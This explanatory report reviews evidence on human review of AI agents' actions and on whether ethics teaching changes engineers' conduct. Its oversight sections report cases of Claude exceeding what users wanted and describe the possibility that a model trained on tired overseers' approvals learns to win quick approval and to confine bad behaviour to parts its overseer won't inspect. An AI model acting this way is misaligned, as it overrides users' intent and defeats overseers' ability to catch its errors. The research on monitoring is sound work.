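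Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

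The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to click from the start. The drop still fits what Bainbridge reported about people watching a source where little happens.

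Having a person catch what the check missed would have achieved little, according to Anthropic's figures on the overlap between the two.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0 percent for the check alone to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Instead, they caught 14.6 percent of the commands that the check blocked and 5.2 percent of those it allowed. A second layer of review adds most when it fails on different cases from the first, but the testers missed nearly all the commands that the check missed.

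Several things limit how far this study's results can be generalised. The testers had no stake in the code and nothing of their own to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching one makes a person more careful. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default the results support.

The design also removed a real user's main advantage, knowing what they meant, because the testers were working on someone else's project. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic described testing the automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work may or may not include deleting the earlier versions.

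Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The difference is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be, because users chose their own mode and people who approve commands by hand may do different work from those who don't. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

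A good automated check must also let harmless actions through. In the earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. With an 89 percent detection rate, the check would stop about nine of the ten and also block about 40 harmless ones. A wrongly blocked action usually requires only another attempt, while a dangerous one might destroy a company's data, so the check can be worth using even though it causes more errors than it prevents.

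The automated check has been the default for individual and team subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Code since August 2026. It returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This saves the user's attention for sessions in which something seems to be going wrong, much as the bank in the earlier example sent only flagged loans to its officer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

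### How overseeing wears people down

Approval fatigue develops within hours and should pass with rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents also has a slower effect, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent all day does less of the underlying work, so their knowledge of it fades. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, because it produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Both problems make them less likely to notice when the agent eventually makes a serious mistake.

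The most original part of the argument is about training. Companies often use people's approval as a sign that an AI system did well, and train later versions to earn more of it. A tired overseer approves work that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the next version may, without anyone intending it, become better at winning quick approval from tired people, which makes careful review even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues add that a system able to predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect could confine bad behaviour to those parts.

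This position paper has no new data and presents the training loop as a possibility. Its evidence for lasting harm comes mainly from other uses of AI and from developers' own accounts of tedious, distracted supervision. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, since detection fell within a session, but it could not detect a loss of skill over months. The colonoscopy studies could, but their results conflict. Approval fatigue therefore seems well supported, while lasting deskilling of people who supervise agents seems plausible but unproven.

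Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work is under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. The users who switched off their prompts also adapted, in a way that weakened oversight.

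Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could group related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work instead of each command. This fits the closer attention that Anthropic's users gave to plans. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between supervised and unaided work, stop rewarding sheer output, and assign reviews to people who do not benefit from approval. Like Neely, Mitchell and colleagues would plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and would treat a miss as a signal for a break or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also surveillance, and that employers could turn it into a performance score. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's, but this did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study. They do not expect any one measure to be enough.

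### What separates the successes from the failures

In these cases, reviewers with more authority to reject a system's output did not do better. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command with a click, and the British doctors could choose whether to use the stethoscope. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, yet they did better than either group. Authority is still necessary, and Article 14 of the AI Act relies heavily on the power to disregard, override and stop a system. But these cases suggest that granting this power is easier than making oversight effective.

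A better predictor is whether the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, and the judge had the arguments in court. The testers had only the text of a command from someone else's project. Radiologists are a partial exception because they worked from the same image as the AI, but they read it before the AI's marks appeared and drew on years of training independent of the AI.

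It also matters whether reviewing is a person's main job or interrupts it. For a radiologist or a hotline worker, making the judgement is the task. A programmer wants working code, and every prompt to review something delays that. More warnings would not change this, but having a colleague do the review might.

The successful arrangements also avoided wasting people's time. In Sweden, a second radiologist read only the 7 percent of mammograms with the highest scores, and the programme needed far fewer readings overall. The stethoscope, by contrast, added steps to every appointment in which a doctor used it, and Claude Code required so many approvals that users turned off the prompts.

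These cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show which feature matters most. MASAI measured cancers, for example, while the hotline study measured whether staff departed from faulty scores. An organisation can still ask the same questions about its own reviewers before relying on them. A loan officer who sees only the figures the software used and must clear 60 files by the end of the day looks more like one of Anthropic's testers than like the hotline staff. An officer who can telephone the applicant and receives only the doubtful files has a much better chance of catching a mistake.

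## Experiments and course evaluations on teaching ethics

The evidence on whether ethics training works is thinner than the evidence on human review, partly because "works" can mean several things.

An ethics course can affect four separate outcomes: knowledge, attitudes, decisions on paper and conduct. After a module on fairness in lending, for example, a student may know that postcodes can make a credit model unfair. She may also care more about such problems and feel more able to deal with them. Given a written case, she may say that she would take postcodes out of the model, and two years later, in a job, she may actually do so. These outcomes correspond loosely to the steps in Rest's model, and a course can succeed at one and fail at the next. Conduct matters most, but it is the hardest to measure, and few researchers have tried.

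### Knowledge and reasoning

An exam can test whether students remember a professional code or can define a measure of fairness. Researchers have been more interested in whether students reason better, and many have used Rest's Defining Issues Test. It presents general moral dilemmas and scores people on how much weight they give to principles instead of self-interest or convention.

Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, used the test to compare two ways of teaching ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One group of 129 students took a full-semester ethics course with a philosopher. Another 109 took an industrial engineering course that included two ethics lectures, two short cases and a group assignment. A control group of 26 had no ethics teaching. Scores rose no more in either taught group than in the control group, so any gain probably came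 from taking the same test twice.

With 26 students in the control group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large benefit, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The test is also general, so a student could learn why postcodes are a problem in a credit model without scoring higher. Still, the result gives universities reason to doubt that an ethics course will improve moral judgement as a whole.

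### Interest and confidence

Most evaluations of embedded ethics measure students' attitudes toward the subject. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that after Harvard's pilot, more than 80 percent of students in every course agreed that the ethics sessions were interesting. This matters to departments that worry students will object to compulsory philosophy, but students can find a session interesting without it changing how they think or act.

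Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto went further in 2022 by adding a comparison group. Their modules concerned contact tracing during the pandemic, where protecting privacy can conflict with protecting public health. Students had to argue for the view of an assigned party, such as health professionals. Before and after, they answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. Somerset's *Notes on "Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses"* gives the averages:

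| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 217 students with two modules | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| 624 students without modules | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The gap afterwards was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium effect. The university did not assign students to the courses at random, and the group without modules had more women and more students who were the first in their family to attend university. But the two groups started with nearly equal scores, so it is hard to explain the gap without the modules.

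*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students look for jobs, summarises the Toronto team's next experiment. A first module again had a benefit, but further modules in the same term added nothing to students' confidence. Scores then fell between terms, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. On the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page, the team concludes that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain the effect. That would be easier to fit into a crowded curriculum, but the effect may fade in working life, because engineers who have graduated get no more modules unless an employer provides them.

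Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) also studied Toronto students on work placements. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* examined whether students who had taken the modules were better at recognising ethical issues at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped. The results suggested that the modules can have an effect outside the classroom, though the paper calls for further assessment. Horton was less guarded in a University of Toronto announcement of a teaching award, where she said "We have evidence that they are better able to identify ethical issues". Recognising an issue is a real step, but a student on placement may still not act on it. The University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* describes one who did act, by organising an event on electronic waste at the company where she was an intern.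 She was a motivated student, though, and might have done the same without the modules.

At Northeastern University in Boston, philosophers taught one or two sessions in each of five computing courses. In one session, students looked for sources of bias in several systems, including the Allegheny County program that gave hotline staff faulty scores, which they partly resisted. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) compared 189 students' answers before and after the sessions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

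| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Whatever the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement served as a check, because the module could not change how sure a student had been before university. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08. Agreement that designers should consider moral implications rose by the same amount, and agreement that other experts are needed rose slightly less. Without a control group, these two small rises are weak evidence of learning. The changes on values in design and on the law were larger, and they remained statistically significant when Kopec and colleagues compared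 them with the check. Many students also had little room to improve, since 64 percent already agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that moral implications matter before they took the module.

Afterwards, students said the module had made them better at noticing ethical problems (4.13) and more motivated to address them (4.03). They did not say it had improved their programming (2.58), so they were not simply agreeing with everything. But students can sincerely misjudge their own abilities, and the doctors who kept following bad advice in earlier experiments probably thought they were checking it.

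### Confidence in people and in technology

Ethics teaching may come with an unwelcome faith in purely technical solutions. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 460 students and professionals in the United States with an education in computing. About 62 percent had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. Those who had were more confident that they could recognise and raise ethical issues ("personal effectiveness" in the index, β = .30). They also expressed more faith in purely technical solutions (β = .17) and were more likely to agree, for instance, that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset.

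The β here is a standardised regression coefficient. It shows how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when the predictor differs by one standard deviation, after adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and student status. This is awkward to interpret when the predictor is a yes-or-no question about a course. On the survey's six-point scales, the coefficients correspond to a gap of about 0.7 points in personal effectiveness and 0.4 points in faith in technical solutions.

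If ethics courses cause both differences, they may produce engineers who are more willing to take on a problem and too confident that they can fix it with code. Such an engineer might delete the postcodes, adjust the model until its error rates match, and never ask whether the bank should automate these decisions at all. Courses could plausibly have this effect because computing courses tend to focus on problems that can be written as a formula and set as an assignment.

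But the survey cannot show that the courses caused anything. Participants answered it only once, after any ethics course they had taken, and the researchers had not assigned them to courses. Confident people may choose an ethics course because they expect to do well in discussion. Optimists may both feel capable and trust technology, whether or not they have studied ethics. Universities that require an ethics course may also differ in what else they teach. Adjusting for age and gender rules out none of these explanations. A tendency to agree with every statement could also produce high scores on both scales, but this explanation seems less likely because people with that tendency would also say that technical training is important, and course-takers did not differ from the rest on that question.

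A university could settle the matter by choosing at random which students take the course first and surveying everyone before the second group begins. It would also need to define "an ethics course". Padiyath and colleagues asked only whether people had completed one, so a lecture on software licences and a semester on justice would both count.

The content of a course may matter a good deal. Course-takers in Padiyath's study had more faith that workplaces respond to ethical concerns (β = .27). *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who had taken a technology ethics course at one American university with 315 others who had similar majors and backgrounds. Students from the course, which covered whistleblowers and institutional failures, were more pessimistic about the industry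 and more inclined to think that developers put their own careers first.

### Decisions on paper

Foster-Hanson and colleagues also asked students to imagine developing products such as facial recognition software. Only some of the descriptions pointed out the ethical problem. Students from the ethics course said they would give more weight to society's goals than other students did (5.7 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale) and less to the company's goals (4.7 against 5.1). They also said they would seek more information and more varied opinions before deciding.

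Students who took the course saw more moral significance in the scenarios overall. But in the paper's discussion, Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference for scenarios that left the problem unstated, though the sample may have been too small to show one. These scenarios are the closest to real work, where nobody labels the ethical issue in a product specification. Students had also chosen the course, and too few answered a survey at the start to measure change. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether the course caused the differences.

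*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on whether showing engineers a code of ethics, a much smaller intervention than a course, changes their decisions. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short cases, mostly adapted from real questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said that they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the cases, among either students or professionals.

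The experiment by McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed a modest but worthwhile effect, such as the code changing one engineer's decision in ten. On a question that splits people evenly, 49 professionals with the code and 56 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. For the students, the difference would have to be about 35 points. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 cases, which made differences even harder to detect. They would have needed almost 400 people in each group to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

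One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The response counts imply that 26 of the 78 people given the code of ethics (33 percent) would write such software, against 28 of the 90 without it (31 percent). The margin of error runs from 12 percentage points fewer with the code to 16 points more, so the code may have done nothing, some good or some harm. The experiment does rule out a large benefit from simply including a code in a company's welcome pack.

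Even that test was slightly biased against finding an effect of the code, because the control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company and some participants already knew that the association had a code. On other cases, the students' answers left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken an employer's confidential data home on a personal drive.

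Twelve of the students (19 percent) and 42 of the professionals (40 percent) were willing to write the test-evading software. The students came from a university course and the professionals from a commercial survey panel, so experience may not explain the gap. The difference is still a reason to be careful about applying findings from students to professionals.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than seeing a code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when asked whether they recognised any news in the cases, and none of them would write the software. Among the other 44, 12 would. Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern, but students who follow the news may differ in other ways. They may also have learned that cheating is expensive, since the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then, though an engineer's refusal protects the public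 from the exhaust whether it comes from principle or from fear of a lawsuit.

There is also evidence that concrete cases help in teaching ethics in the sciences. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), Antes and colleagues found modest benefits overall. Courses did better when students worked through cases actively and learned a method for reaching a decision. But these benefits are mostly in reasoning and attitudes. A later meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues (2017) did not attempt to assess behaviour because almost none of the underlying studies had measured it, as Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer point out in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020).

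### What students bought for lunch

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer set out to measure behaviour directly. Cokelet and Singer, who is probably the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, expected students to eat less meat after a class on the subject. But Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors on measures from answering students' emails to stealing library books.

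The researchers chose to study meat eating for two practical reasons. Most philosophers who write about factory farming think people should eat less of its products, so good teaching should push students in one direction. Also, a university restaurant records what each student buys.

The experiment involved 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In one week, some discussion groups read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film with factory-farm footage. The other groups did the same with the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers later obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with campus cards.

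Calling this a randomised study, as people often do, is only partly right. In the spring term, students sorted themselves into paired groups without knowing that the topics would differ, which is close to random. The researchers could not arrange this in the autumn. Before the class, though, the two groups bought meat at the same rate.

Afterwards, meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of larger purchases ($4.99 or more) among students who had discussed it, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. The decline was spread across many students, and only one seemed to have turned vegetarian. The effect showed no sign of fading over the several weeks the researchers could follow.

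A second test in the same study did not confirm this. All students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. In both groups, 10 percent of those who used it chose a meal without meat. Only a third of students redeemed the voucher, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Students may also have treated themselves because someone else was paying.

The three philosophers repeated the study with improvements in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). Most of the teaching assistants on the meat topic were not vegetarians this time, whereas in the first study all were. Only half the discussion groups watched the film. The table shows, for both studies, the share of larger purchases that contained meat.

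| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity class | 52% | 52% |
| Second study, meat class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second study, meat class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second study, students in none of the courses | 52% | 53% |

The fall without the film could be due to chance. When the researchers counted all purchases, including snacks, the fall was from 30 to 25 percent, which was barely statistically significant. Students with non-vegetarian teachers cut back about as much as those with vegetarian ones, which makes it less likely that they were copying a teacher they admired. The result supports the first study but doesn't confirm it beyond doubt, because card records covered only 113 of the students taught, and the comparison group came from outside the courses and was not chosen at random.

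The second Riverside paper describes a third experiment, by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles heard about the effects of meat on the climate and health. The share of their lunches and dinners with meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

Students' statements about meat were a poor predictor of what they bought. In the first study, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of purchases with meat was only −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. In the second, some students agreed after the class that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month. Meat was still in 32 percent of their larger purchases, compared with 47 percent for those who had not agreed. This is a serious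 problem for the many evaluations that measure only attitudes. If stated intentions predict food purchases this poorly, a higher score for confidence in raising ethical issues is weak evidence that a graduate will raise one with a manager.

### From lunch to software

The meat studies are the best evidence that ethics classes can change what people do. Ordinary teaching that took less than an hour of class time changed a habit that students repeat every day. Engineers also make small decisions alone, such as whether to record a user's location, which privacy setting to make the default, or whether to compare a model's error rates between groups before calling it finished. If a class changed these decisions as much as it changed students' lunch choices, 70 in every 1,000 would be different, which could matter a great deal across a large company's products.

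Most of the decisions that worry people about AI are harder than choosing lunch. A student who wants to avoid meat can pick the cheese sandwich from the same counter, at a similar price and without asking anyone. In Rest's terms, wanting to act requires little sacrifice and carrying it through is easy. An engineer who wants to remove postcodes from a credit model may need a manager's agreement. It may also be unclear what the right decision is, whereas the students at Riverside could easily tell which meals contained meat.

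The charity class suggests that ethics teaching may not lead engineers to turn down well-paid projects, since doing so is closer to giving up luxuries than to ordering a different sandwich. Students who read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were slightly less willing to plan to give them up than the students who had discussed meat. They may have reacted against the demand, or better understood how much they would have to give up.

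A student may take an ethics module in her second year and not face her first serious decision at work until several years later. The effect of the module may have faded by then, since both the Toronto scores and the Occidental purchases drifted back towards their earlier levels within months. Howland's research found that work experience was more important than courses in teaching engineering students professional ethics, though a workplace can teach bad habits as well as good ones. An hour of training just before a team designs a hiring system seems likely to be more useful than an hour at university, but none of these studies tested that.

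None of the evaluations and experiments described here measured what engineers build after training. Foster-Hanson and colleagues call for research on people who already make decisions about technology. Software is unusually well suited to such research because companies record every change to their code. An employer could randomly choose which teams take a course first, then have reviewers count how many products collect unnecessary data or skip a test for bias, without telling them which teams were trained. Universities could start by comparing what students build for an assignment that never mentions ethics. Toronto's programme had reached more than 8,000 enrolments in computer science courses in a single year, enough to detect even a small difference.

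## Surveys and interviews on what engineers do with ethical concerns

Choosing where to apply for a job is often the first serious ethical decision of a computer scientist's career. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, published in May 2026, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about that decision. Their universities all taught AI ethics in some form.

### Students looking for work

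Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job and named the large technology companies they had applied to. They also said how much it would concern them if their work served military purposes, or if their employer exploited workers, harmed the environment, invaded people's privacy or damaged mental health. When the answers seemed to conflict, the researchers pointed this out. For example, a student who objected to military work but had applied to Amazon would be shown examples of the company's military contracts and asked whether these changed anything.

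Respondents ranked pay first of the six listed factors, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. About 65 percent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

A student who ranks ethics sixth because every employer she is considering seems acceptable may still refuse to work for one that isn't. The answers about conflicts are more informative. Among respondents who had some concern and had applied to a company linked to it, 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply for jobs there. Of those who wouldn't change their minds, about a fifth said that salary and prestige mattered more. Another fifth wanted to do more research or thought it depended on the role, and a similar share argued that such companies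 are impossible to avoid or gave another moral justification.

When respondents explained how concerned they were, the most common answer (18 percent) was moral disengagement, in which people protect their good opinion of themselves by playing down a harm or placing the responsibility elsewhere. Others feared unemployment, and one said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Several argued that the company would hire someone else anyway, the same problem that Williams's chemist George faced. Some students approved of military work and said it would be an honour, so a lack of concern did not always mean that students had not thought about the question.

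The survey probably overstates hypocrisy. Respondents who chose "slight concern" said they would avoid teams directly involved in a harmful activity but would still apply to other teams at the same company, so those who then applied to another team were acting consistently. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and only 12 to 17 people per issue answered whether they had known of a company's record. Without a comparison group of students who had never studied ethics, the results can't show that the teaching failed. At the six universities with the most respondents, only one syllabus explicitly treated students as future workers with moral choices of their own.

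### Does concern fade during a degree?

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed engineering students at four American colleges. During their degrees, students came to attach less importance to their ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Students whose programmes emphasised these matters more tended to care more about them. Cech also found that graduates' concern for public welfare did not recover once they started work.

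Later research is less gloomy, but not encouraging for ethics teaching. In *Influences on U.S. undergraduate engineering students' perceptions of ethics and social responsibility*, Howland, Claussen and colleagues (2022) followed 226 students at four other universities from 2015 to 2019. The students' willingness to disengage morally stayed about the same overall. Those who had received formal ethics instruction rated more social and political issues as important than those who had not (7.4 out of 12 against 6.4), but the gap did not grow during the degree. The most likely explanation is that students who already cared about these issues chose the courses.

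Students who took a service-learning course, which combines study with community work, did become less willing to disengage. But the researchers made at least 75 comparisons between groups over time, and only four were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Most of the original 757 participants also stopped answering, and those who continued may have cared more about ethics. The study could therefore have missed a decline like the one Cech found. Howland and colleagues cite an 18-month study by Bielefeldt and Canney in which 57 percent of engineering students did not change significantly, 20 percent became more socially responsible in their attitudes and 23 percent less so.

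Computing students may need more attention than other engineers. Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, surveyed 982 Georgia Institute of Technology students at or near graduation. Computing students averaged 4.84 on a seven-point scale of how obliged they felt to use their professional skills to help others, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. Only 8.9 percent of the students invited gave usable answers. The survey also took place at the end of the degree, so the difference could come from studying computing or from the kind of student who chooses it.

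### What happens when an engineer objects

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. About 74 percent said that, under pressure, they would build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. The other 26 percent said they would refuse or take the matter higher.

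Miklian and Hoelscher see this as a sign that resistance is hard and rare. But if 26 percent of engineers would object, and each decided independently, a team of five would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one objector. The greater doubt is whether 26 percent would actually object, because the question was hypothetical, the sample was not random, and the students in the meat studies often failed to do what they had said they would.

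In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked engineers about ethical concerns from their own experience. They collected 115 survey responses, mostly from experienced engineers, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The outcome of an objection depended heavily on how much of the employer's business it threatened.

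| Object of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in a safety simulation for lifting cranes | The employer investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client dismissed the concern, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left, and doubts that the client could deploy it without him |
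| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it pointless to raise the concern |

The insurance engineer noticed the problem, judged it correctly by his own standards and proposed that the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary so that someone could check them. In Rest's terms, he completed every step except the last, where better ethics training would have helped him little. However, the researchers recruited people with concerns, so all of Widder's respondents had already noticed a problem, and the study is no evidence that other engineers notice enough problems.

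Engineers had more success when they presented a concern as a business problem. One steered a project away from identifying strangers' faces and towards the narrower task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He had raised concerns about bias and surveillance with his managers, but he also argued that the team was too understaffed for the harder task. Direct refusal sometimes worked too. Another engineer feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered.

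Some resisted more quietly. One engineer, asked to build a system for evading spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. Doing this can stop a harmful product without anyone taking the risk of speaking out publicly, but it leaves managers unaware that anyone objected.

Resignations had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left, while another respondent's employer hired a replacement. Whether people could take the risk often depended on their savings, dependants or immigration status. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find another. An ethics course does not change any of this, though it could teach students how to negotiate and whom to approach for help.

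### Responsibility somewhere else in the chain

An engineer may also recognise a harm and sincerely believe that preventing it is someone else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI. Different teams and companies build and combine the parts of modern software, so an engineer can work on one part without understanding the rest. This also makes it easy to assume that whoever uses the part next is responsible.

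One interviewee built demonstrations of machine translation from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components because others had made them, and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. Another engineer, who led work on virtual-reality training for defence clients, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. Each position is reasonable by itself, but a hiring company at the end of a chain of such people may lack both the data and the expertise to find the bias that everyone upstream left it to catch. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

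The engineers had ethical concerns, and one team acted on them after a client asked it to track garment workers by video. An engineer who watched the footage saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person who looked closely at the footage, so showing engineers more of how customers use their work might help more than another checklist.

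Company leaders in the same study sometimes acted on ethical concerns without pressure from engineers. One interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts for ethical reasons. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part in it. Another said his company had dropped a customer after press reports of unethical use, because the publicity threatened profits.

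### Staff whose job is ethics

Many large technology companies employ people to promote ethics, which should mean that someone is responsible for it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of ethics teams. Their coworkers were generally friendly, but they seldom had the authority to require a change or delay a product.

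Three features of company life made their work harder. Leaders set launch dates, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only when the product was nearly finished. Companies also rewarded measurable results such as revenue and user numbers, while the benefit of preventing a harm was hard to measure. An intern whose job was to argue for slowing down harmful activity on a platform had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships the work depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

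The staff adapted their approach, with one avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help teams build a better product. Reviews also went better early in a project, when the team could still change direction. These successes depended on persuasion and on who happened to be involved, so a similar problem in another team might go unaddressed.

Speaking up remained a personal risk. A man the researchers call Dave had started his company's work on AI ethics but left, partly because he had no protection and expected to become the whistleblower if a product went wrong. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a prominent Black researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

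Interviews can show why people speak up or keep quiet, but not how often an engineer's concern prevents harm. Engineers who resign rarely find out what became of the product, and interviewees may not think to mention a problem that a colleague fixed quickly. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the most serious cases may be missing. A company could learn more by recording every concern that staff raise and what happens to the product afterwards.

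### When employees act together

A group of employees is harder to replace than one. The best-known case is the protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the programme, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

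The protest changed Google's course, but it did not stop Maven. Other contractors continued the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir, a data-analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for a system that grew out of Maven. Google also returned to military work and won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons, less than seven years after making it. Google replaced that outright ban with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", a safeguard with a mixed record.

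By then, protest had become riskier. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2025 after protests over its work for Israel's military. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the military had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. It kept other contracts with the ministry. The newspaper's evidence probably influenced Microsoft at least as much as the protests did, though employees had kept attention on the issue.

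Employees who left Palantir achieved less. As Widder and colleagues note, its chief executive said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for the US immigration authorities, but the contract continued. Google could give up Maven without much damage to its main business, whereas Palantir depends on government customers. The table above shows the same pattern for individual engineers' projects.

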